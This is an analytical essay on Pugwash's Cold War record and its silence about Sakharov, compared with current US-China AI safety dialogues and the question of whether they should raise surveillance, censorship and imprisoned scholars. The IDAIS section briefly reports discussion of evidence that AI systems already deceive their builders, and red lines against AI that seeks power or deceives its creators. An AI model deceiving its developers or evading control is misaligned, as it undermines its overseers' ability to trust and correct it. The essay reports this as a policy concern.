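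The United States and NATO had rejected Brezhnev's moratorium before the fourth workshop met in May 1981. Official talks on the missiles opened in Geneva that November. The workshops had been urging such talks since January 1980, but so had many others. In a paper for the fifth workshop, the British analyst Simon Lunn credited Chancellor Schmidt of West Germany with breaking the deadlock on a visit to Moscow. Bernard Feld wrote after that workshop that its conclusions were much the same as those of two years earlier. He thought governments could have avoided the worst of the situation if they had heeded them.

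Brezhnev's announcement early in 1982 that he had halted SS-20 deployment in Europe is the best candidate for a success, and Kaplan claimed some credit for it. The timing fits, because at a meeting the previous December, with Zagladin present, Feld had suggested that either side could declare a moratorium on its own and keep to it as long as the other did the same. But Brezhnev had already been offering a moratorium for a year, and he gave up little by pausing deployment while leaving his existing missiles in place.

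In June 1983 Pugwash's Executive Committee recommended that NATO postpone its deployment if the talks had failed by December. NATO went ahead, and the Soviet side broke off the talks. Kaplan concluded in Pugwash's January 1984 newsletter that the world was worse off than before the negotiations started.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two governments eventually destroyed 2,692 of the missiles within three years, according to Brookings (2016). This was close to what the workshops had wanted. But as Stephan Kieninger explains, NATO's policy rested on the premise that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up, and the workshops had argued for the reverse. It is hard to credit them with a treaty that followed NATO's deployment, which they had opposed. The treaty doesn't prove that NATO was right either, because the deployment first led to the collapse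 of the talks, and the agreement came only after Gorbachev had taken power.

### Pugwash's claims and other people's findings

Pugwash took a more generous view of its record. Its annual report for 1986–87, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed twelve contributions. They included removing nuclear weapons from Europe, which the two governments were then negotiating, and encouraging unilateral steps such as Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, attended Pugwash's thirtieth anniversary conference and was friendly but more careful. He thought its most evident achievement was providing a forum where new ideas could circulate. He wrote that any idea that ended up in a treaty could normally be found much earlier in some Pugwash report. That may well be true, but Pugwash produced a great many reports, and many of the ideas in them led to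 nothing.

Historians have concentrated on Pugwash's earlier years, so there is less independent evidence about the 1980s. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite a distinction between a group's direct influence on state policy and its indirect influence. There is no good evidence that the Geneva workshops directly influenced either side's decisions on missiles.

The case for indirect influence is better, but it rests on different meetings. From 1984 Pugwash also held workshops on conventional forces, where West European researchers developed the idea of "non-offensive defence", which meant cutting the weapons most useful for attack, such as tanks. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), recounts that they put the idea to Gorbachev's advisers at the Moscow forum of February 1987. Three of the researchers and von Hippel then wrote to Gorbachev about it. He thought this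 had "probably" helped provide the intellectual basis for Gorbachev's decision in late 1988 to remove 10,000 tanks, half of them from Eastern Europe. Von Hippel was not a detached observer, since he had helped write the letter and had joined Pugwash's governing board in 1987. Still, the researchers had worked on the idea in Pugwash workshops while Sakharov was in Gorky, and this is the strongest example of what continued access produced.

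Pugwash's chemical weapons group also arranged for Western scientists to visit a chemical plant in East Germany. Stone quoted a participant who said it was the first such visit. The visit would have been difficult to arrange without the goodwill of a communist government.

The Soviet participants themselves were less of an asset. For most of Sakharov's exile, Pugwash was protecting its access to a group headed by Moisei Markov, whose position many Western participants felt had become a sinecure. When he resigned in 1987, a senior American participant was pleased that Pugwash had an opportunity "after some dormancy". Markov's successor, Vitaly Goldansky, belonged to a committee led by Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy whom Gorbachev listened to.

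### The propaganda charge

In 1980 the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence received a report alleging that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to promote propaganda. This was not the committee's own finding. Rotblat said in a 1998 lecture that the Soviet side had obviously sent a few people to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. Both accounts could be true, because a genuine scientist could still carry a government's message.

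Pugwash's published statements give some support to the charge. In December 1983 the Executive Committee asked both sides to freeze their deployments, but it also wanted to return to the situation of the previous month, when the SS-20s were in place and NATO's new missiles were not. It thought earlier Soviet offers to reduce the SS-20s would then still stand. It also praised the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first and urged NATO to make the same promise. Many Western experts held similar views independently of Moscow. But Stone observed in 1987 that Pugwash's statements needed Soviet approval and so could never openly oppose Soviet positions. Publicly supporting Sakharov would have been the easiest way for Pugwash to show that it could sometimes do so.

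Some of the attacks on Pugwash were absurd. Followers of the American extremist Lyndon LaRouche put up posters against it in Venice and, by Kaplan's account, got into press conferences to spread lies. Kaplan suggested that being attacked this way might be a mark of success. Flora Lewis's criticism in the *New York Times* deserved a more serious answer than it got, because she had attended two Pugwash workshops.

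### Did people leave?

There is no sign that anyone resigned from Pugwash over Sakharov. It is harder to know how many scientists declined invitations because of him, since people rarely publish their reasons for declining.

The Dutch group made the angriest protest from inside, writing that Pugwash had "debased its name and credibility", but it was complaining that the Council had not done enough for the two Soviet participants whom Canada had kept out of Banff. Markov also wrote a bitter letter of resignation, citing his health and his disappointment that Pugwash kept too low a profile and paid too little attention to complete disarmament.

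In a paper for the 1987 conference, Rotblat wrote that Pugwash seemed to have become "alienated" from the mainstream of the scientific community. Its silence about Sakharov and Orlov, for whom thousands of scientists had signed pledges, may have contributed, but Pugwash was also secretive, ageing and hard to join. Kaplan told the conference about five common criticisms: Pugwash was elitist, its participants were getting old, the public hardly knew it, the same people ran it for too long, and other groups did similar work. He did not mention human rights, either because he had heard few complaints about Pugwash's silence on Sakharov or because he preferred not to pass them on.

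### Two Nobel Prizes

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) suffered a much more public embarrassment. Bernard Lown led this doctors' movement jointly with Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist and deputy health minister who treated the Kremlin's leaders. When IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, critics pointed out that Chazov had signed a letter against Sakharov.

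The letter, dated 26 September 1973, came four weeks after the one from the forty academicians. Chronicles, which was hostile to the movement, printed it in full. The signatories, all medical scientists, said Sakharov had discredited "the honor and dignity of a Soviet scientist", and called any statement against the easing of international tensions "blasphemous". Chazov was now receiving the prize Sakharov had won in 1975, while Sakharov was still confined in Gorky.

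When a reporter asked Chazov about the letter at a press conference, he said he hadn't expected the questions to start with that topic. Then a Soviet journalist had a heart attack, and the press conference ended as Chazov and Lown, both cardiologists, rushed to help him. Lown complained that the criticism was one-sided and said that anyone who pointed a finger should look in the mirror, though nobody was keeping his critics in America under police guard.

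The immediate damage to Chazov's movement was greater than anything Pugwash suffered, but this had little to do with which organisation had behaved better. Three of the forty academicians had ties to Pugwash, but few people in the West had heard of them, and Pugwash's best-known leaders were Hodgkin and Rotblat. Chazov was one of the two people accepting the prize. His movement, which said it had more than 100,000 members, depended on public support, whereas Pugwash preferred small private meetings and gave reporters few chances to ask awkward questions. If Pugwash had won the prize in 1985 and sent Markov to help collect it, he could have expected much the same reception as Chazov.

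The case against Pugwash is nevertheless more serious in one respect. Chazov's signature was one man's act, seven years before the physicians' movement began, whereas Pugwash's leaders had Sakharov's own letter of 1975 and remained publicly silent throughout his exile.

Pugwash did not win its Nobel Peace Prize until 1995, when it shared the award with Rotblat for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. There is no sign that the award caused a row over Sakharov like the one ten years earlier. Sakharov had been dead for almost six years, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the news about nuclear weapons that autumn was of French tests in the Pacific. Rotblat also had no letter like Chazov's to explain. We can therefore learn very little from the calm reception about whether people thought Pugwash had been right to keep quiet.

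### The Federation's three years out of Moscow

The Federation of American Scientists is the best test of whether Pugwash needed to stay silent. It worried about the same weapons and wanted to talk to the same Soviet Academy, but it had publicly defended Soviet colleagues since 1975. Stone described the consequences in the Federation's *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983).

Some months after Sakharov's exile began, Stone applied for a visa to go to Moscow and complain about it. The Soviet authorities politely refused. The Federation then refused to receive Soviet Embassy staff unless they came at the ambassador's explicit request. "We might not be a sovereign state, but we had our pride!" Stone wrote. The Federation was therefore partly responsible for the break. Stone had not visited the Soviet Union since 1975, but he mentions no earlier visa refusal.

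In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for defences against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. A group of Soviet academicians wrote an open letter asking whether American scientists now thought such defences could work. According to von Hippel, then the Federation's chairman, only the Federation answered directly. Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy, sent it a friendly reply. The Federation then proposed sending a delegation and warned that it would complain about Sakharov. The Soviet side agreed, and in November 1983, about three years after Stone was refused a visa, Velikhov welcomed him, von Hippel and two colleagues to Moscow.

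The Americans kept their word during talks in Tbilisi. They told Velikhov and Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, that Sakharov was being strangled intellectually, and asked whether he could be moved nearer Moscow or to a hospital for academicians. Gromyko walked out after a while. Velikhov stayed but said there was a real problem of secrecy. Another Soviet participant told Stone that the bureaucracy considered him persona non grata and that it had been hard to get him in. Back in Moscow, Stone spent two hours with Elena Bonner at the American Embassy.

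None of this ended the talks, although official negotiations on the missiles in Europe collapsed that same week. The two groups agreed to meet in the United States the following May for a conference on the treaty limiting missile defences. In December Velikhov flew to Washington for Senator Edward Kennedy's forum on nuclear war, and the Federation helped host his delegation.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to put earthquake sensors near Soviet nuclear test sites to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. The Soviet foreign ministry would not accept the plan, so Stone suggested going through the Soviet Academy. By that summer American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the main test site. Von Hippel thought the project had a considerable political effect because it showed, before the 1987 missile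 treaty, that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil. Scientists who had publicly defended Sakharov helped arrange the project while he was still in Gorky.

In October 1987 Stone wrote that the Federation's influence in Moscow had "never been higher". He was judging his own organisation, but in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov also named it as one of his channels to the West. Andrew Sessler, who had founded SOS, was the Federation's vice-chairman in 1987.

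### Would Pugwash have got off as lightly?

Pugwash might not have been able to protest as the Federation of American Scientists did and still keep its Soviet contacts. The Federation resumed its contacts when the Soviet government badly wanted American allies against Star Wars, and without Reagan's speech it might have waited longer. As an American lobby group, it could also lose those contacts for a few years and carry on. Pugwash had Soviet members on its Council and would have had little purpose if they had stayed away for long. The Federation could take risks partly because Pugwash, which it had exempted from its boycott, was still meeting.

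Pugwash's leaders also had one good reason to fear a walkout. In 1975, with Sakharov's permission, Stone wrote to Pugwash to propose inviting Sakharov to its meetings in the Soviet Union. The head of the Soviet group, probably Markov, who by 1987 had led it for more than fifteen years, later told Stone that the group had discussed the request and decided that none of them would attend if Sakharov did. This is the clearest known threat of a Soviet boycott of Pugwash. But it concerned Sakharov's presence at a meeting in the Soviet Union, not criticism from Western colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested it.

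Another reported threat is disputed. Bonner told Stone that in October 1982 the Soviet authorities had threatened to end talks on nuclear weapons with a US National Academy delegation if it met her. Marvin Goldberger, who led the delegation, denied this. He said the American Embassy had told them Bonner was planning a press conference around the lunch, and they had thought this too provocative for the first day of talks. Bonner found it absurd that Moscow would give up disarmament talks over a dinner.

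Soviet participants at Pugwash tolerated people who had sided with Sakharov. Richard Garwin, who had signed the Federation's pledge, attended the Geneva workshops of December 1981 and December 1983 alongside Markov and Pavlichenko. John Holdren, who chaired the American Pugwash committee, was one of the four Americans who visited Velikhov in November 1983. Less than three weeks after the delegation raised Sakharov's case in Tbilisi, he attended the ninth Geneva workshop with five Soviet participants and wrote the report on it. This suggests that Hodgkin, Rotblat and Feld could have signed a letter for Sakharov in their own names without driving the Soviet participants away, although Moscow might have taken more offence at Pugwash's officers than at an ordinary participant.

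But if Pugwash had spoken out in 1980 and lost its Soviet participants for as long as the Federation lost its access, it would have missed about six of the Geneva workshops. No government is known to have changed its missile policy because of these workshops. The conventional forces workshops, which more plausibly influenced policy, had not yet begun. Pugwash's leaders could reply that they were keeping a channel open for a crisis, and that in 1980 they could not know whether one would come. That argument is reasonable, but it became weaker in June 1981, when the US National Academy began regular talks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Academy.

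## Should AI dialogues with China stay silent on human rights?

Western participants in talks with China about artificial intelligence have mostly kept to technical dangers, much as Pugwash kept to weapons. If they say nothing about individual prisoners, their silence is easier to excuse than Pugwash's, because they seem to pass fewer public judgements on anyone. They have less reason to leave out surveillance and censorship, since the Chinese state uses AI for both and its AI safety standards require some of the censorship.

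### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans complained about China's use of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on its sale. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue* describes this as a result of the Geneva meeting, so the American complaint evidently did not prevent an agreement.

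It may have done other damage, since the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts but Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026) reported that neither government mentioned human rights in its official statements on the meeting. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both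 announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both describe the subject as "risks and benefits", which could include almost anything. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel.

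Earlier in the year, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had proposed a "race to the top" on AI safety. But on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, the ambassador listed "democracy and human rights" in *People's Daily* among four red lines that the United States must not challenge. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rights advocate blasts China's 'red lines' warning ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) connects the warning to a request by several members of Congress that Trump seek the release of four named prisoners. It is not clear whether he did.

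The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Surveillance, censorship and detained scholars do not appear in September's announcements on AI or in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting.

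### The scientists' dialogues

The closest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helped convene the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. In their Beijing statement, the participants recalled that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

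That statement proposed its own red lines, under which nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human control, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice the scientists asked for emergency agreements between states and for research into checking one another's safety claims. In Shanghai they discussed evidence that AI systems already deceive the people who build them. IDAIS's summaries of the four statements do not mention surveillance of citizens, censorship or imprisoned scholars. Judging by those summaries, a government could use a fully obedient AI system to track its critics without crossing any of the red lines.

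Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run one with a Tsinghua centre since 2019, meeting in neutral countries. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, focuses mostly on assessing risks and building systems that work as specified. It also has a heading for "downstream impact assessment", which is broad enough to include surveillance.

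As with Pugwash, the published texts cannot show what people said in private, and someone may well have asked about a prisoner over dinner in Shanghai.

### Who wants human rights left out?

Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi first agreed in November 2023 to talk about AI, makes the clearest case for leaving human rights out. It argues that condemning Chinese surveillance in the official dialogue, "however justified", would lead to a dead end. It asks China to show the same restraint about American export controls on advanced chips. This is fairer than what Pugwash did, because both sides give up their main grievance. But the Americans raised the misuse of AI in Geneva a few months later, and an agreement on nuclear weapons still followed.

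MacCarthy and Schonander also want narrow technical talks. They list subjects to exclude, including export controls and Chinese access to American models, but never mention human rights. CNAS, another Washington think tank, is more realistic in *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024). It accepts that China will bring up export controls and the United States will bring up repression, and asks both to move on quickly.

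*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two countries' concerns already overlap. This is a sensible way to choose topics, but like the custom of consensus at Pugwash, it excludes any subject that one government refuses to discuss. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS.

Chinese writers tend to describe the same policy as good manners. In Beijing Review (2026), a law professor who directs a research centre on technology and human rights recommends "shelving differences". According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that meets with Brookings, Beijing has consistently asked for technical engagement "rather than politicized discussions".

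### Who objects?

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang makes the most careful objection. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) accepts that some cooperation with China is necessary because advanced AI could be catastrophic, but objects that American negotiators may mistake the government's priorities for those of the whole country. In a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. But the Chinese government has censored critics, imprisoned human rights lawyers and crushed independent organisations, so the lack of visible opposition doesn't show that people agree with it.

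Neither Wang nor the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group, asks anyone to stop talking to China, though HRF (2026) cites her article and warns against AI guardrails that come "at the expense of ignoring" repression. Force Distance Times (2024) takes a harder line, saying cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". It expects Beijing to offer a show of cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology and data.

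Wang, HRF and the two Brookings commentaries do not mention Sakharov or Pugwash, so the comparison below with the Soviet case is not theirs and should be judged separately from their arguments.

### Is surveillance part of AI safety?

It is harder to keep surveillance out of a discussion of AI than it was to keep Orlov's labour camp out of a discussion of missile ranges, since a Pugwash leader could at least argue that the camp had nothing to do with missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes how the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, use AI with mobile apps and biometric records to identify and detain people they consider untrustworthy, mainly Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. *The party's AI*, a report by Robin, Attrill and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, documents how the state uses newer systems, including large language models, for surveillance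 and control. The institute's magazine, The Strategist, drew the conclusion in the headline *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*.

China does not limit its definition of AI safety to machines escaping human control. If it did, I think a dialogue's organizers could reasonably argue that what governments do with the machines they control is outside the meeting's scope.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined Chinese AI safety standards due to take effect that November. The standards include tests of whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". Contributors to the standards included ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that had signed a set of AI safety commitments, and two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety.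 So some of the people who write the political tests also meet Western scientists to discuss safety.

The narrow technical agenda is less neutral than it looks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for making them behave as intended. Developers can use many of the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent or from discussing the Tiananmen massacre. Chinese companies can already censor their models well enough without American help, so this is no reason to refuse the exchange. But a Western participant who hears a Chinese colleague report that a model passed its safety tests should ask what the tests checked for, a technical question that would bring up censorship if answered honestly.

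Sakharov's argument about closed societies also applies more strongly to AI than to missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a model in a data centre can do. An incident channel is useful only if officials in Beijing know about the incident and want to report it. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A Chinese engineer who noticed something alarming in a model would have reason to fear similar treatment. American companies also have motives to hide an accident, but their employees and American journalists can expose one at much less risk.

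### Scholars in prison

Two of the four prisoners named by members of Congress are scholars. Ilham Tohti, an economist at Minzu University in Beijing, wrote about the treatment of Uyghurs and ran a website meant to improve their relations with the Han Chinese majority. A court in Xinjiang sentenced him to life imprisonment for separatism in 2014. In 2019 the European Parliament gave him its human rights award, the Sakharov Prize. Rahile Dawut, an anthropologist at Xinjiang University and a leading expert on Uyghur folklore, disappeared in December 2017. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that follows Chinese political prisoners, confirmed in 2023 that she too was serving a life sentence.

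The other two are Gulshan Abbas, a retired doctor, and Ekpar Asat, who founded a Uyghur social media platform. Asat is the closest of the four to the technology industry. The authorities detained him in 2016, soon after he returned from a US State Department programme for visiting professionals, and he is serving fifteen years.

These sentences are longer than Orlov's or Shcharansky's, but none of the four has the standing among AI researchers that Sakharov had among physicists. Physicists had read his papers, and those who built weapons knew what he had achieved. The thousands of them who signed pledges for him and Orlov were defending colleagues, whereas an AI researcher who campaigned for Tohti or Dawut would be defending a stranger from another field. Sakharov wanted scientists to defend strangers too, but far fewer people are likely to sign.

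China once had a famous scientist in Sakharov's position, the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, whom Western newspapers called China's Sakharov. He took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing after the Tiananmen massacre and stayed for about a year before the Chinese government let him leave. No AI researcher of comparable fame is known to be in a Chinese prison today.

Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, is not in prison, but her case is closer to the subject of the dialogues. In 2019 she criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway, and she later warned that a proposed national system of online identity would greatly expand the state's control. Her subject would fit easily into a meeting about the risks of AI. Wang reports that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and that state media attacked her. Yao, a founder of IDAIS, and several of its other Chinese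 signatories also work at Tsinghua.

In 2026 the Chinese government also barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated their sale of the firm to Meta, which it eventually blocked on national security grounds. This looks a little like the treatment of refuseniks whose work had given them access to secrets, though the Manus ban arose from a business deal and the executives had not asked to emigrate.

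### What Chinese participants risk

Jeffrey Ding, an American expert on Chinese AI who later worked with Siddiqui, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2019 that police use of facial recognition against minorities was "completely off limits" as a topic for China's AI scientists (*In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*). There is little reason to think the topic has become safer since. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that Chinese experts will generally avoid stating views that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent ones may sometimes be speaking for the government.

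IDAIS exposes its participants more than Pugwash did, because it prints signatories' names and employers under each statement. Signatories have included the heads of the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and RealAI, who have businesses to lose. If the Western scientists insisted on a sentence about Xinjiang, every Chinese participant would have to sign it or publicly refuse. This is a strong argument against putting such a sentence in a joint statement, but it does not apply to a separate letter signed only by Western scientists.

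Chinese participants could fairly raise some complaints of their own. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative to find economic spies, and soon started prosecuting academics, many of them born in China, for failing to disclose Chinese funding. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The Chinese government repeatedly protested against the programme, which the department ended in February 2022. Human Rights Watch also says that Western police doctrines and technology companies helped to inspire Chinese surveillance.

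A scientist who believes in Sakharov's equal standards should be willing to discuss all of this. The cases differ greatly in severity, since Chen had a lawyer, a free press and an employer who paid for his defence, and he went back to work. But Western participants would be more credible on Tohti if they had also spoken up for Chen.

### Silence

Calogero feared that a group that made public statements by consensus would end up criticising only one side. IDAIS seems to have avoided this by criticising neither side. Its summaries contain nothing like the Pugwash Council's criticism of the neutron bomb or Israel's air raid, so its silence about prisoners looks more consistent than Pugwash's did.

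Access to Chinese experts may be worth more than Pugwash's access to Soviet experts, which seems to have done little to change missile policy. Soviet and American diplomats had negotiated about nuclear weapons for decades, but official talks on AI have barely begun, so an unofficial dialogue can more plausibly tell governments something new. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who expect even the official talks to be useful mainly for learning about Chinese advances and weaknesses.

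This supports leaving individual prisoners out of joint statements, but not leaving out the political half of China's safety standards, because the participants would then misdescribe their own subject.

### Quiet diplomacy

Quiet diplomacy would be easy to try. In both Beijing and Shanghai, IDAIS's scientists met with senior Chinese officials after their discussions. One of the scientists could have privately asked an official about Rahile Dawut, and perhaps one did. Sakharov wanted Western visitors to do the same for Soviet prisoners.

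There is little evidence that private appeals worked in the Soviet Union when nobody backed them up in public. Handler moved on from them to open warnings, and Sakharov's colleagues in Moscow advised visitors not to rely on them. Chinese officials today may also be harder to persuade than Soviet officials were. Soviet leaders wanted Western science and trade badly enough to let some people go, and China depends less on either.

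On the other hand, ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* (2025), an extract from a book on defending human rights, argues that Beijing still cares a great deal about its reputation. If that is right, an official may take a private request seriously when they know that a public one could follow. A scientist who makes such a request should write down the date, the official's name and what each of them said, and give a copy to someone trustworthy. Without such a note from Pugwash's officers, nobody can tell whether they ever asked about Sakharov.

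### A division of labour

This is roughly the present arrangement. The AI scientists have kept to AI, while members of Congress have named the prisoners and human rights groups have appealed to Xi. On 16 September 2026, a week before he arrived in Washington, Chinese Human Rights Defenders led some thirty organisations in addressing him directly. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *An Open Letter to Chinese Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping* (2026) called for specific improvements in human rights.

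American scientists divided the work similarly in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists campaigned for Sakharov while Pugwash talked to Moscow. But some people, such as Garwin and Holdren, did both, so Soviet officials heard about Sakharov from people whose views on missiles they wanted to know.

There is less sign of such an overlap today. The open letter came from human rights organisations, whose criticism Beijing expects and can ignore. Beijing would pay much more attention to a letter from Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed three of the IDAIS statements. Mary Robinson, a former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights who signed the Venice statement, comes closest to linking the two groups. Her signature shows that IDAIS does not exclude people with a record of defending human rights, and that Chinese scientists will sign a statement alongside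 one.

China could refuse a visa to a scientist who both joined dialogues and spoke out on human rights, or discourage its own experts from attending. The Federation survived being shut out of Moscow for about three years, but a new organisation that exists only to hold dialogues might not last that long without any. It would be safer for individual scientists to sign letters in their own names, without involving the organisers.

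### Adoption

An AI researcher could also follow Stone's scheme by withholding some form of cooperation until a chosen prisoner was free. A report described by HRF counted 3,000 papers that leading Western universities, including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, had written with two Chinese laboratories tied to the surveillance apparatus. Refusing to work with those laboratories would be a fitting protest on behalf of someone imprisoned in Xinjiang, and would be worth doing even if it freed nobody.

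Adoption would probably give scientists less leverage over Beijing than it gave them over Moscow. Soviet computing badly needed American expertise in 1977, but Chinese AI research is much closer to the American level, and Washington already withholds what China wants most. It restricts advanced chips, and in the summer of 2026 it also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. Compared with these restrictions, a professor cancelling a lecture in Shanghai would be the "minor perturbation" that Feshbach predicted in 1980.

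Many AI researchers in American universities and companies were born in China and have family and co-authors there, a further problem that the Soviet boycott hardly faced. If refusing to work with Chinese institutions became common, people might start to suspect these researchers, as they did during the China Initiative. Adoption limits this danger better than a general boycott because the scientist names one prisoner and one form of cooperation. He can still welcome a Chinese student or attend an IDAIS meeting, just as the Federation's pledge let its signers attend Pugwash.

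The prisoner's wishes matter too. Sakharov could smuggle out letters saying he wanted scientists to refuse cooperation. Dawut cannot, so an adopter would have to ask her family. Nobody should adopt Lao without her consent, since she is still free and foreign support could make things worse for her.

### Conditional participation

The most demanding approach would be to refuse any talks until China released its prisoners. Sakharov himself rejected that condition for disarmament talks, and the case against it is at least as strong for AI, because several generations of models could appear during a three-year break. In Jewish World Review, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that the two governments should simply learn what each fears about AI, without "negotiating some package deal".

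Smaller conditions are easier to defend. The Western delegates at Hamburg in 1980 attended, complained about Sakharov, and got their sentence on human rights because they were ready to leave without an agreement. China is under less pressure to reach an agreement than the Soviet delegates were, so the same tactic might produce no statement. That loss would be tolerable, since the conversations are probably worth more than the statement.

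The delegates at Hamburg could also quote the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union had signed. No document about AI has the same standing, but China has agreed to some useful wording. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which includes the protection of human rights among the issues AI raises. In 2021 it joined other UNESCO members in adopting a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance. Neither text is binding, but scientists could ask that a joint statement refer to the UNESCO recommendation, as the Pugwash Council referred to Helsinki at Banff. Chinese participants could sign that more safely than a sentence about Xinjiang, because their government has accepted the wording. Like the Banff statement, it would be weak unless someone also named a case elsewhere.

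Another reasonable condition concerns the guest list. Pugwash protested when Canada kept out two Soviet invitees, but seems never to have tested the Soviet group's threat to stay away if Sakharov came. The organisers of an AI dialogue could privately ask Lao whether she wants to speak about facial recognition at a meeting outside China. If she said yes, they could invite her as they would any other expert, and see whether the authorities let her travel and whether the other Chinese participants still came.
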